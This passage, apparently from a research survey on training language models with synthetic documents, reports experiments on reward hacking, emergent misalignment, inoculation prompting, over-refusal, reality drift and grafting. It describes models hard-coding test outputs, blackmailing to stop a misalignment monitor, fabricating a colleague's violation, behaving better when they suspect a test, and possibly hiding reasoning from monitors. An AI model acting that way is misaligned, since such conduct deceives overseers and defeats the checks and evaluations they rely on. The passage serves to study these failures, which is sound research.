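Training on harmless narrow behaviour can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by training on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A model can learn a narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that the broadly misaligned solution is more stable and efficient, which may be why training tends to produce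 it.

Inoculation prompting limits this spread by requesting the unwanted behaviour during training but not in use. For example, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, describe telling a model to hard-code a solution that passes the tests. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. They argue that the prompt already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it answers in general.

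A prompt can protect a model only during training that the developer controls, and it has room for only a short message. Documents could carry a longer argument and might protect the model in any later training, so Jose and Stastny tried them.

### Documents in favour of reward hacking

The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find and fix flaws in their training environments. They then trained the model with RL on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect test cases, so a proper solution would fail.

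The model could pass by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. It could also end the program before any test ran, with an exit code that signaled success. This second hack is a working version of the invented table of passing tests. The system prompt described both hacks in every condition. For comparison, the researchers ran the same RL on the original Llama, with and without an inoculation prompt, and trained models in a repaired environment where neither hack worked. They did five runs for each condition without documents and four for each condition with them.

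Three evaluations measured misalignment outside the coding tasks.

- In Petri, an automated auditing tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the model through 101 scenarios and scored it on eight kinds of misconduct, such as deceiving a user unprompted.
- Monitor Disruption is a variation on the agentic misalignment evaluation. The model learns that a system able to detect misalignment is about to come into use, and can stop it by blackmail.
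- In Frame Colleague, the model assists a trading firm that will expand its AI program if one more human manager is caught breaking securities rules. The model can fabricate the violation.

The overall score is the average of ten numbers: eight from Petri and one from each of the other tests.

### Approval without protection

Before RL, the documents appeared to have worked. The model professed the belief on every test that Jose and Stastny borrowed from Slocum and colleagues, including when challenged. It also approved of hacks from the RL runs more than the original Llama did, whether the researchers presented them as its own or as another model's. On average, it was more positive about hacking with no special prompt than the original Llama was with one of the inoculation prompts.

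After RL, all the models that had learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time. Those trained on the documents had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those trained without them, and scored higher on all ten components. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five, the actual division gave the largest difference, so p = 1/126, or about 0.008, which is the lowest value possible with so few runs.

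The inoculation prompts kept the original Llama's misalignment close to that of models that never learned to hack. They also helped the document-trained models, although one of the two worked unreliably on them.

The document-trained models started hacking sooner, usually within 10 to 15 steps, so they might seem to have had more practice at it. Jose and Stastny argue that they did not, because of how their RL algorithm works. It samples several answers to each problem and gives answer i, with reward r_i, the advantage

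A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training reinforces answers with a positive advantage. Once every answer exploits the same reward hack and earns the same reward, none has an advantage and the model almost stops changing. Misalignment also stayed level after that point, which supports the paper's argument.

### Misalignment before RL

Some of the gap existed before any model had learned to hack, because the documents alone raised the Monitor Disruption score from about 0 to about 0.9. This test makes up a tenth of the overall score, so the increase added roughly 0.09 to the total. The table doesn't show this increase.

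| | Original Llama | Llama trained on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| After learning to hack | 0.298 | 0.432 |
| Increase | 0.033 | 0.134 |

On these scores, RL increased misalignment about four times as much in the models trained on documents. After RL in the repaired environment, the document-trained model scored only 0.334, so most of its increase came from learning to hack.

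Jose and Stastny aren't sure why the documents had such a large effect on Monitor Disruption. They point out that critics consider this kind of scenario unrealistic, and suggest that the model may treat the belief it learned as a bad one. Diluting the documents with more web text did not reduce misalignment, which rose slightly at 90% and 99% web text. They take this as a sign that the misalignment may come with the belief itself.

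This is puzzling, because the 99% mixture contained only about 1,500 synthetic documents and should have implanted the belief less strongly. Another possibility is that training a finished chat model on plain text undid some of its safety training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly suggests that misalignment after fine-tuning a safety-trained model may be entangled with forgetting. Training a copy of Llama on web text alone would help separate the two explanations.

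This initial effect may not require approval of hacking. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce MacDiarmid and colleagues' results. They used about 70,000 documents that described particular hacks but neither emphasized nor played down any link with misalignment. Training on the documents alone increased misalignment in two of four open models, Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported no such increase.

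### A link that did not exist before

Jose and Stastny's explanation is that SDF can add an association more easily than it can remove one. Pretraining presumably taught the model to connect reward hacking with misbehaviour, and the documents had to break that connection.

To test this, they wrote about 19,000 documents (59 million tokens) claiming that AIs that reward hack also tend to be consequentialists, judging actions by their outcomes. RL on the original Llama had barely changed how often it gave consequentialist reasons in moral dilemmas, so the model seems to have had no strong association between reward hacking and consequentialism. The researchers trained Llama on the documents, then gave it the same RL on hackable problems. The resulting model gave consequentialist reasons much more often than the original Llama or versions trained with only the RL or only the documents.

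The documents had therefore changed what the model learned from hacking. Li and colleagues reported the same kind of interaction with cheeses. Here it appeared with less than a third of the text that had failed to protect the model from misalignment.

But the two experiments differ in more than whether the association was new. One measured the reasons a model gives in moral dilemmas, while the other included tests of what it does as an agent. Jose and Stastny also acknowledge that their first corpus both opposed an old association and added one between hacking and helpfulness. The positive control shows that SDF can steer this RL, but not which difference between the experiments mattered.

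### Why removal could be harder

Bayes' rule suggests a reason for the asymmetry. Earlier examples of seeding raised the prior probability of a good rule or character. Jose and Stastny's documents also had to change how strongly a hack counts as evidence of bad character. If each hack were independent evidence, then after n hacks

odds of bad character = prior odds × [P(hack | bad) / P(hack | good)]ⁿ

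Suppose the prior odds of bad character are one to a million, and the model expects a bad assistant to hack 50% of the time and a good one 1% of the time. The ratio in brackets is 50, and four hacks bring the odds to about 6 to 1 in favour of bad character. Suppose documents then persuade the model that even good assistants hack 25% of the time. The ratio falls to 2, but 20 hacks are still enough to make the odds about even. Weakening the association this much only delays the shift towards bad character, and to prevent it the documents would have to bring the ratio very close to 1.

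An inoculation prompt can do that, because a good assistant and a bad one would both hack if told to. Adding an association is also easy on this account. If the documents describe consequentialists as only twice as likely to hack as other assistants, repeated hacks compound that small difference. Real training does not treat every hack as fresh evidence, so the numbers should not be taken literally.

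The calculation also helps explain why this attempt failed while other attempts to counter what a model has read were more successful. Models have learned from fiction to expect AIs to resist shutdown, yet Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail with stories about AIs that behave well. Those stories changed the model's expectations of its own character, and later training did not keep supplying evidence against them. Seeding can apparently counter an existing association under those conditions. It is harder to make a model see thousands of its own hacks as innocent.

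### Documents that may have strengthened the link

The model ended up more misaligned than one that never saw the documents, whereas documents that were merely too weak should have left the two about equal. Outside Monitor Disruption, learning to hack had raised the original Llama's score by only 0.033, so there was little effect for the documents to remove. Jose and Stastny suspect that their documents strengthened the association between hacking and misalignment more than they inoculated against it.

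One document, an imaginary magazine essay, shows how this might happen. It opens with a real case of an AI driving a boat in circles to collect points, and calls the case a warning. It then argues that hacking is a valuable source of information and should no longer count as a symptom of misalignment. To predict this text, the model has to learn that discussions of reward hacking often mention misalignment, even though the essay rejects the connection.

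In *Negation neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large Qwen model on documents about six false claims, with detailed warnings at the start and end that the contents were untrue. The model's belief in the claims still rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, almost as high as the 92.4% reached without warnings. When the researchers put the same documents in the prompt instead, the model largely rejected the claims.

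The wording of the denial mattered. When new documents denied two claims within the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold," belief was 0% for one and 7% for the other. The 7% was for the claim that an invented man was a dentist. After training on many statements that he was not, the model denied the claim in open questions but still sometimes wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank. A model can therefore learn a denial and still pick up the association it denies. Leaving words related to dentistry out of the loss reduced the belief rate to 1.6%.

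Jose and Stastny did not test whether this happened with their documents. A corpus that described the benefits of finding flaws without mentioning misalignment would be a useful comparison, as would one that described the hacks neutrally.

When the RL prompt also described the hacks, two of Golechha and colleagues' Olmo 7B runs with neutral documents had average misalignment rates of 10% and 15%, compared with about 4% for runs without documents. There was no such gap with Olmo 32B. The comparison is rough because the runs with and without documents also started from different checkpoints.

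### Dose, adapters and a single model

Jose and Stastny give scale as their main limitation. They used 200 million tokens of synthetic text, while pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions. A larger corpus might have broken the association, but if the documents were strengthening it, more text could have made the problem worse.

They also trained only a low-rank adapter, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that training all the weights works better for implanting wildly false facts. The adapter was enough to change the model's stated opinions and teach it the association with consequentialism, but it may have been too limited to undo an association spread throughout the model.

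The corpus may also have been too general. Jose had already found in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (2026) that simple inoculation prompts that work in toy experiments do not scale, and that complex traits require more specific prompts. Documents about the two hacks in the RL environment might have worked better than essays on hacking in general.

All the results come from one model and one environment, which matters because the strength of the original association probably varies. Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may connect reward hacking with immorality less strongly than Claude does, which could explain why hacking led to misalignment inconsistently in their experiments. On two tests, they also found the most misalignment in runs with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Jose and Stastny found. But the rates were low and the error bars wide, and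 Golechha and colleagues agreed in a discussion of their post that the result is weak evidence.

A 2026 study by Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, cited by Jose and Stastny, offers some support from another setting. It used documents and demonstrations based on a constitution to limit the misalignment caused by training a model only to be helpful. Adding the documents to the demonstrations did not improve alignment, and made the models more likely to misbehave under particular conditions.

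The comparison between documents and prompts isn't purely a test of belief, either. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can tie a learned trait to that prompt, so the trait is weaker without it. This can't be the whole explanation here, because the runs without inoculation also used a fixed prompt describing the hacks, and the models still became misaligned. But a prompt can affect training and then be removed, while the effect of documents remains in the weights.

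*Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* describes attaching an adapter that carries the unwanted trait during training. This suppresses the trait better than inoculation prompts do, without having to persuade the model that the trait is acceptable. Wichers and colleagues found that these prompts work better when they elicit the unwanted behaviour more strongly. If inoculation depends on producing the behaviour temporarily, documents that teach lasting approval of it are a poor substitute.

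### Choosing norms that fit

Seeding should therefore work best when a norm agrees with what the model has already read about the conduct. Honest reporting is such a norm, because a great deal of ordinary writing condemns people who make up results. The accountants' newsletter only has to extend that judgement to AI agents. A newsletter claiming that inventing figures helps test the controller's attention would have to overcome that judgement, and could remind the model of it.

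Some norms require exceptions to familiar judgements. A developer might want a model to exploit flaws when asked to look for them, without becoming less trustworthy elsewhere. Jose and Stastny note that Claude's constitution includes the idea of inoculation prompting. Anthropic's training on it may be more effective than their smaller experiment. For training that the developer controls, stating the permission in the prompt would be safer.

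Earlier training can give such a prompt its meaning. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers written in capitals, with the prompt "You are Bob." The prompt limited the spread of Spanish about as well as asking for Spanish directly, though the equivalent prompt for Alice limited capitals less effectively. Both associations were new, and the prompt was present throughout the second stage. O'Brien and colleagues' invented token, described earlier, works similarly.

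Before relying on a seeded exception, a developer could train a copy of the model in an environment with known flaws, let it learn to exploit them, and test its behaviour on unrelated tasks. Jose and Stastny's belief tests all suggested that the seeding had worked, and the problem appeared only after this kind of training.

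## Overgeneralization and other side effects

Training on documents can have side effects even when the norm they teach is sound. An agent that has learned to report missing work may also report it when nothing is missing. Training on documents about thousands of invented offices and companies may also change what the model treats as real.

### From "if X then Y" to "always Y"

Google DeepMind's interpretability team encountered overgeneralization while preparing chat data for Gemini 3 Flash. To teach the trait "appropriate agency", it wrote examples of the model asking for clarification when a user's question is too vague. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable on its own, and the problem was visible only in the dataset as a whole.

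The missing examples were clear questions with plain answers. The rules "ask when the question is vague" and "always ask" predict the same replies to vague questions, so no number of vague questions can distinguish them. If a model that always asks would answer a clear question plainly only one time in a hundred, then by Bayes' rule each such example shifts the odds by about 100 to 1 towards the intended rule. Two would outweigh prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against it. A real model needs more than two, because it could learn to answer sums plainly and still ask a question whenever someone wants a recipe. The examples have to cover many kinds of request, which is one reason mixing in ordinary chats helps.

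The team suspects that documents can fail in the same way. If every document about honest reporting featured an agent that had missed something, a model could learn that reports always contain gaps. After reading all forty interviews in a set, it might then falsely report that a few recordings had failed to load, even though the documents were meant to teach honesty.

This is why the master text needs the exceptions and trade-offs described earlier. When the norm is honest reporting, some documents should describe an agent that opened all nine ledgers and simply gave the totals.

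### Counting patterns across a dataset

Google DeepMind's team built a procedure that looks for patterns across many documents, because someone who reads them one at a time will not notice that a third of them share the same twist. A language model reads several batches of examples and lists the recurring structures, turns of phrase and behaviours in each batch. The team merges these lists and keeps only the patterns that appeared in more than one list. It then turns each remaining pattern into a question for a grading model, which counts both loose and unmistakable matches in a larger sample.

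In the Gemini chat data, this turned up two patterns, each in more than 20% of examples. One was the habit, described earlier, of validating the user's feelings first. The other was opening with a sentence that directly agreed with or rejected the user's premise. When the team removed the examples with this second pattern and trained again, the share of the model's answers that opened this way fell from 52% to 41%.

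Removing every flagged example produced only a modest drop, so most of the habit must have come from elsewhere, such as examples the grader missed or the model's ordinary chat training. Deleting examples also removes whatever else they taught. For a trait like asking for clarification, adding examples without the trait seems more promising than removing examples with it.

Neither deletion changed the model's score on the delusion test, so the team would not have found these habits from that score. Checking the data before training also takes fewer resources than training a model and tracing its behaviour back to the data. The procedure works on documents as well as chats, but the team expects different generators to overuse different clichés, so a list of banned patterns made for one model may not suit another.

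### Unneeded refusals and stray names

The most familiar overgeneralization of a safety norm is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest, a standard test for this, pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that look similar, such as asking how to kill a process on a computer. A model scores well only if it refuses the unsafe requests and answers the safe ones.

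Experiments on seeding have mostly measured whether models stop doing harmful things, and a model that refuses too much would also do well on that measure. Nutter and colleagues include XSTest, a test of over-refusal, in their SDF study, but leave it out of their summary scores for capability. Their documents also taught traits such as optimism and concern for animals, which have little to do with refusing. How much over-refusal a corpus of safety norms causes is therefore still largely unknown.

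The design of XSTest would suit other norms too. To test honest reporting, half of the tasks would contain a real gap and the other half only an apparent one, such as a connection that dropped and then recovered. The share of false alarms in the second half would measure overgeneralization directly.

Researchers have measured another kind of spread, in which a model mentions the contents of its training documents in unrelated conversations. *Your model organisms might be fried* (Tan, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines model organisms, models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it. Some came from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden quirks, and were trained on documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI model, and Nexus, the fictional laboratory that made it.

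The Qwen versions trained on documents mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus in 15.2% of 18,584 completions, although no prompt told the model that it was PRISM-4. In a sample of 300 such mentions, 41% came in reply to prompts unrelated to AI, technology or the model's identity, which amounts to about one in sixteen of all completions. In around half of those cases, the model also described its own hidden quirk as an established fact.

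Readers of the post disagreed about how serious this was. One argued that the models' quirks were more prominent than ideal for testing auditors, but that "fried" was too strong a word. Another had found similar leaks in many other public model organisms, and described a way to find them. It has the trained model write many completions and ranks them by

gap(y) = log p_trained(y) − log p_reference(y)

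where p_reference comes from a trusted model without the special training. (The reader's team uses perplexity, a measure derived from the same probabilities.) Completions with a large gap are ones that the training made much more likely. The instilled behaviour often appeared among the top 10 or 100. A developer could use this ranking after seeding to see what else the documents had taught.

### Treating invented things as real

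Nutter and colleagues found that SDF can also change how a model treats invented names that, unlike PRISM-4 and Nexus, never appear in the documents. They call this effect reality drift.

To measure it, they gave models unfinished statements such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the endings "real" and "fictional". They averaged the results over seven wordings and several system prompts, which gave each name a score from 0 to 1. Their list of about 150 names included real things such as Marie Curie and penicillin, well-known fiction such as Narnia and HAL 9000, and names they had made up, such as tavoxidine and Orrenhaus Labs. They searched the web to check that the made-up names matched nothing. Reality drift is then

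separation = mean score of real names − mean score of invented names

drift = separation before SDF − separation after SDF

The researchers trained models on documents about four AuditBench quirks: concern for animals, misplaced optimism, writing code that only passes the tests, and self-promotion. When they trained the finished chat version of Qwen3-14B on these documents, the probability it assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. The probability for the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%.

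These percentages come from a forced choice between two endings, so they don't show that the model would tell a user Harry Potter exists. A general bias towards the word "real" could explain part of the result. Real names already scored above 90%, so such a bias would mostly raise the scores of fictional names and narrow the gap between the two, even if the model could still tell fact from fiction.

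In another test, which used linear truth probes to read Qwen3-14B's internal activations, the separation between real and made-up names fell from 30 points to about 10. Here, though, most of the change came from real names, whose average fell from 76% to 60%, while the average for made-up names rose only from 45% to 50%. The model seems to have become less able to distinguish real names from made-up ones, rather than to have started believing in wizards.

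A probe's AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen real statement above a randomly chosen fictional one, so a general shift in all the scores doesn't affect it. On Qwen3-14B the AUC fell substantially, from 84% to 65%. On Llama 3.3 70B it fell only from 84% to 82%, although the forced-choice separation fell from 78 points to 23. The larger model apparently still ranked real things above invented ones internally, but its answers reflected this much less.

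Either kind of damage would undermine a norm about honest reporting. An agent checking a list of suppliers that includes the fictional Orrenhaus Labs may report in good faith that every company on the list exists.

### Preferences that lose their strength

SDF on a finished chat model also weakens the model's preferences. To measure this, Nutter and colleagues made models choose between pairs drawn from 500 items and fitted a score to each item, so that a larger difference in score meant a more reliable choice. They then calculated the average strength of preference, or decisiveness:

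decisiveness = average of |2P(x over y) − 1|

P(x over y) is the fitted probability that the model prefers x to y. The strength is 0 if the model picks at random (P = 0.5) and 1 if it always makes the same choice. The strength does not depend on which item the model prefers, so training that gave a model new but firm preferences would not lower it.

Decisiveness fell from 65% to 33% on Qwen3-14B and from 85% to 42% on Llama 3.3 70B. For a typical pair, the drop on Qwen3-14B is like going from choosing the favoured item 83% of the time to 67%. A developer who seeds a value wants the model to act on it reliably, so a method that makes the model's preferences less reliable in general works against that goal.

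The loss also occurs with other kinds of training data. *Your model organisms might be fried* reports lower decisiveness in almost every model organism it tested, including some trained on narrow chats. Several of these models still did well on a test of general knowledge, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the damage. One critical reader thought decisiveness might measure something real but found the post's other evidence weak.

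Some of that other evidence has a simpler explanation. One AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model. A developer of AuditBench replied that the team had trained the Qwen models in a format without reasoning, which probably caused the problem.

### Grafting the documents' effect onto a finished model

Nutter and colleagues suspect that SDF does this damage by interfering with the post-training that made the model coherent. To avoid the interference, they train the documents into the base model and then transfer the result. If θ_base stands for the base model's weights and θ_post for the finished model's, they first find the change Δ that makes θ_base + Δ predict the documents well. The grafted model is then

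θ_graft = θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

The right-hand side adds two changes to the base model, one from training on the documents and one from post-training. Each change was learned without the other, so the sum only approximates a model trained on the documents and then post-trained.

The table compares grafting with ordinary SDF on the finished model. Scores are out of 100 and averaged over the four quirks. "Trait shown" is a grader's rating of how clearly the model displays its quirk in answers to 200 prompts designed to bring it out.

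| Model | Training | Trait shown | Real vs made-up separation | Real vs fiction separation | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | No documents | 25 | 87 | 85 | 65 |
| Qwen3-14B | Ordinary SDF | 61 | 31 | 39 | 33 |
| Qwen3-14B | Grafting | 54 | 70 | 63 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No documents | 27 | 78 | 87 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary SDF | 75 | 23 | 50 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Grafting | 43 | 66 | 81 | 73 |

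Grafting avoided roughly 70–80% of the drift on made-up names and implanted belief in the documents' own fictional entities at least as strongly as ordinary SDF did. On Llama, however, grafting raised the score for displaying the quirk by only 15 points, compared with 47 for ordinary SDF. The researchers acknowledge that stronger traits tend to come with more damage, so some of grafting's advantage on Llama may reflect a weaker intervention.

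An experiment with five false claims on Qwen3-14B gives a fairer comparison, because it uses an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary SDF model that believed the claims about as often as the grafted model did (84% and 82%). Grafting did much less damage at this similar level of belief. The grafted model had a decisiveness of 60, compared with 33 for the ordinary model, and its separation between real and made-up names was 81, compared with 60.

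The advantage was smaller in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, where grafting avoided 37% of the reality drift. Chat data were also harder to graft. After training on bad medical advice, 15% of the finished model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, but almost none were after grafting at normal strength. The researchers had to triple Δ to get a similar rate.

The document tag described earlier is an easier remedy. With a tag at the start of each document, the Qwen model trained by ordinary SDF gave made-up names an average score of 28%, down from 59% and close to the 23% that grafting reached without a tag. However, the tag also lowered the trait score by about 13 points, which would put it slightly below the grafted model's. Slocum and colleagues had found that a tag hardly weakens belief in a fact, but it seems to weaken the effect of training more when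 the documents are meant to change behaviour, as in seeding.

### What happens when the documents come first

Most of this damage may not occur when developers use seeding as intended. Nutter and colleagues also trained the Qwen3-14B base model on documents about animal welfare and then post-trained it, in the normal order. This model scored made-up names only 5 points higher than a control did, so it had almost no reality drift. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it scored 92%, compared with 65% for the grafted model and 3% for a model given ordinary SDF after the same post-training. The post-training used only 200,000 examples, far fewer than a production model gets.

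Experiments on the Olmo 3 family support the same conclusion. The researchers trained adapters at several stages and applied each one to every checkpoint in the same line of post-training, including earlier ones. Only the adapter trained before any post-training left the models' preferences and sense of reality mostly intact. Adapters trained after supervised fine-tuning did about as much damage as those trained at the end of post-training.

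This affects how to read earlier experiments, because several of them applied documents to finished chat models, including Jose and Stastny's study, in which the documents raised misalignment on one test before any RL, and Li and colleagues' blackmail tests. A model whose preferences have become unreliable may behave differently for reasons unrelated to what the documents say. General ability can suffer as well. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* did not track it until a reader asked, then ran two standard benchmarks and concluded that lost performance was something to keep in mind.

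The success of grafting raises a doubt about seeding. The researchers suggest that grafting works because what a model learns from documents is largely independent of what post-training changes. If the two were fully independent, documents could not change what a model learns from demonstrations. But the post-training in these experiments had little to do with the documents' subject, so there was little for the documents to influence. The researchers expect grafting to be less suitable where later training builds on what came before.

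### Whether models could come to distrust their makers

Reality drift makes models too ready to accept invented claims. In *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026), Alexandre Variengien worries that more capable models could instead become too suspicious. Such a model could notice that many of the documents about well-behaved AIs came from a language model and are not mentioned anywhere else in the training data. It might conclude that its makers had invented part of its world because they did not trust it.

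Variengien also argues that a model's character has to fit what the model has learned about its own history. One role it could draw from fiction is the child who discovers that their parents have hidden the outside world, and rebels. A model that identified with this role might scheme against its developers. Variengien expects seeding to work well up to moderate levels of capability and then fail in ways that are hard to notice. He prefers honest training data, and cites Claude's constitution as a text that sets out principles without trying to change the model's beliefs about the world.

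Readers of the post raised several objections. One pointed out that no experiment supports the prediction. This reader thought a model with no positive starting point would be more likely to resent its later training than a model given one would be to resent the documents. The same reader proposed telling the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that this would not make the stories much less effective, since neither a document's supposed source nor a notice calling it false did much to weaken ordinary beliefs.

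Another reader argued that a model probably doesn't know enough about its situation during the document stages to resent anything. To object later, it would have to recall the documents in detail. By then it would have seen synthetic text made for many other purposes, and it would have no obvious reason to single these documents out. The documents would also have already served their purpose of giving RL a good starting point.

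Variengien accepted that openness was an easy precaution and that the evidence for his view was weak, but he still defended the mechanism. Tice and colleagues used about 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, while Slocum and colleagues used 20 million, so results from the smaller corpus may not apply to the larger one. He also distinguished documents that make claims about the world from synthetic mathematics problems, which don't. If large amounts of text can give a model a lasting good character, they could also give it a lasting suspicious one.

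Current evidence supports this argument's premise better than its conclusion. Slocum and colleagues' probes could detect many implanted falsehoods, partly from features related to the documents' style, so models seem to represent some of these documents differently. But in the experiments on reality drift, models became more credulous after SDF, and no study has found the resentment that Variengien describes. The argument is about future models, so these results can't refute it.

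The risk also depends on whether the documents present invented events as fact. An invented accountants' newsletter reporting that a real firm adopted a real product is a fabrication, but it deceives nobody if its heading labels it an illustration of the developer's norms. This matters particularly when the norm is about honesty, because a model that has learned to object to invented figures could reasonably object to invented newsletters too.

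### Learning to recognize a test

As mentioned earlier, OpenAI raised the possibility that its documents had taught models to recognize alignment tests. A model that suspects a test may behave better for as long as the suspicion lasts. If a is the share of test runs in which it does, then

measured misconduct = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time otherwise. If training on synthetic documents raises the share of test cases in which it suspects a test from 30% to 80%, measured misconduct falls from 14.6% to 5.6%. In real use, where the model suspects nothing, the rate is still 20%.

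The documents in OpenAI's experiment could plausibly have this effect. They included papers, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters as well as fiction, and the news feature about the silent AI monitor presents its story as "a controlled study". A model trained on thousands of such texts could learn that an AI alone with a tempting secret is usually in an experiment.

Test awareness can explain only part of the results. The gains were substantial on two tests, blackmail and difficult decisions, which a model might well recognize as artificial. The gain was small or absent on replayed ChatGPT conversations, which look like real use. But other artificial tests showed no large gain either. Greater salience of alignment failures would explain the same pattern about equally well.

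Test awareness is a less likely explanation for Kutasov and colleagues' results with fiction, because their stories did not describe blackmail or the other test scenarios. But a story about an AI that faces a moral choice could still make similar prompts look staged. Researchers could check by comparing models on realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same situation, and by counting how often the models' reasoning mentions being tested. When Google DeepMind's team audited its Gemini models, it had a checker assess each scenario's realism at the start, so that the models would be less likely to suspect a test.

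A model's written reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI suggests that making alignment failures more salient could make models harder to monitor, but has not measured this. A model that has read a lot about how researchers catch deceptive AIs might learn which thoughts attract attention and leave them out of its written reasoning. Developers can limit this risk through their choice of what the documents describe. The accountants' newsletter, for example, describes an agent in an ordinary office reporting two missing ledgers to a controller who wants to close the books, and it teaches the model nothing about evaluations.
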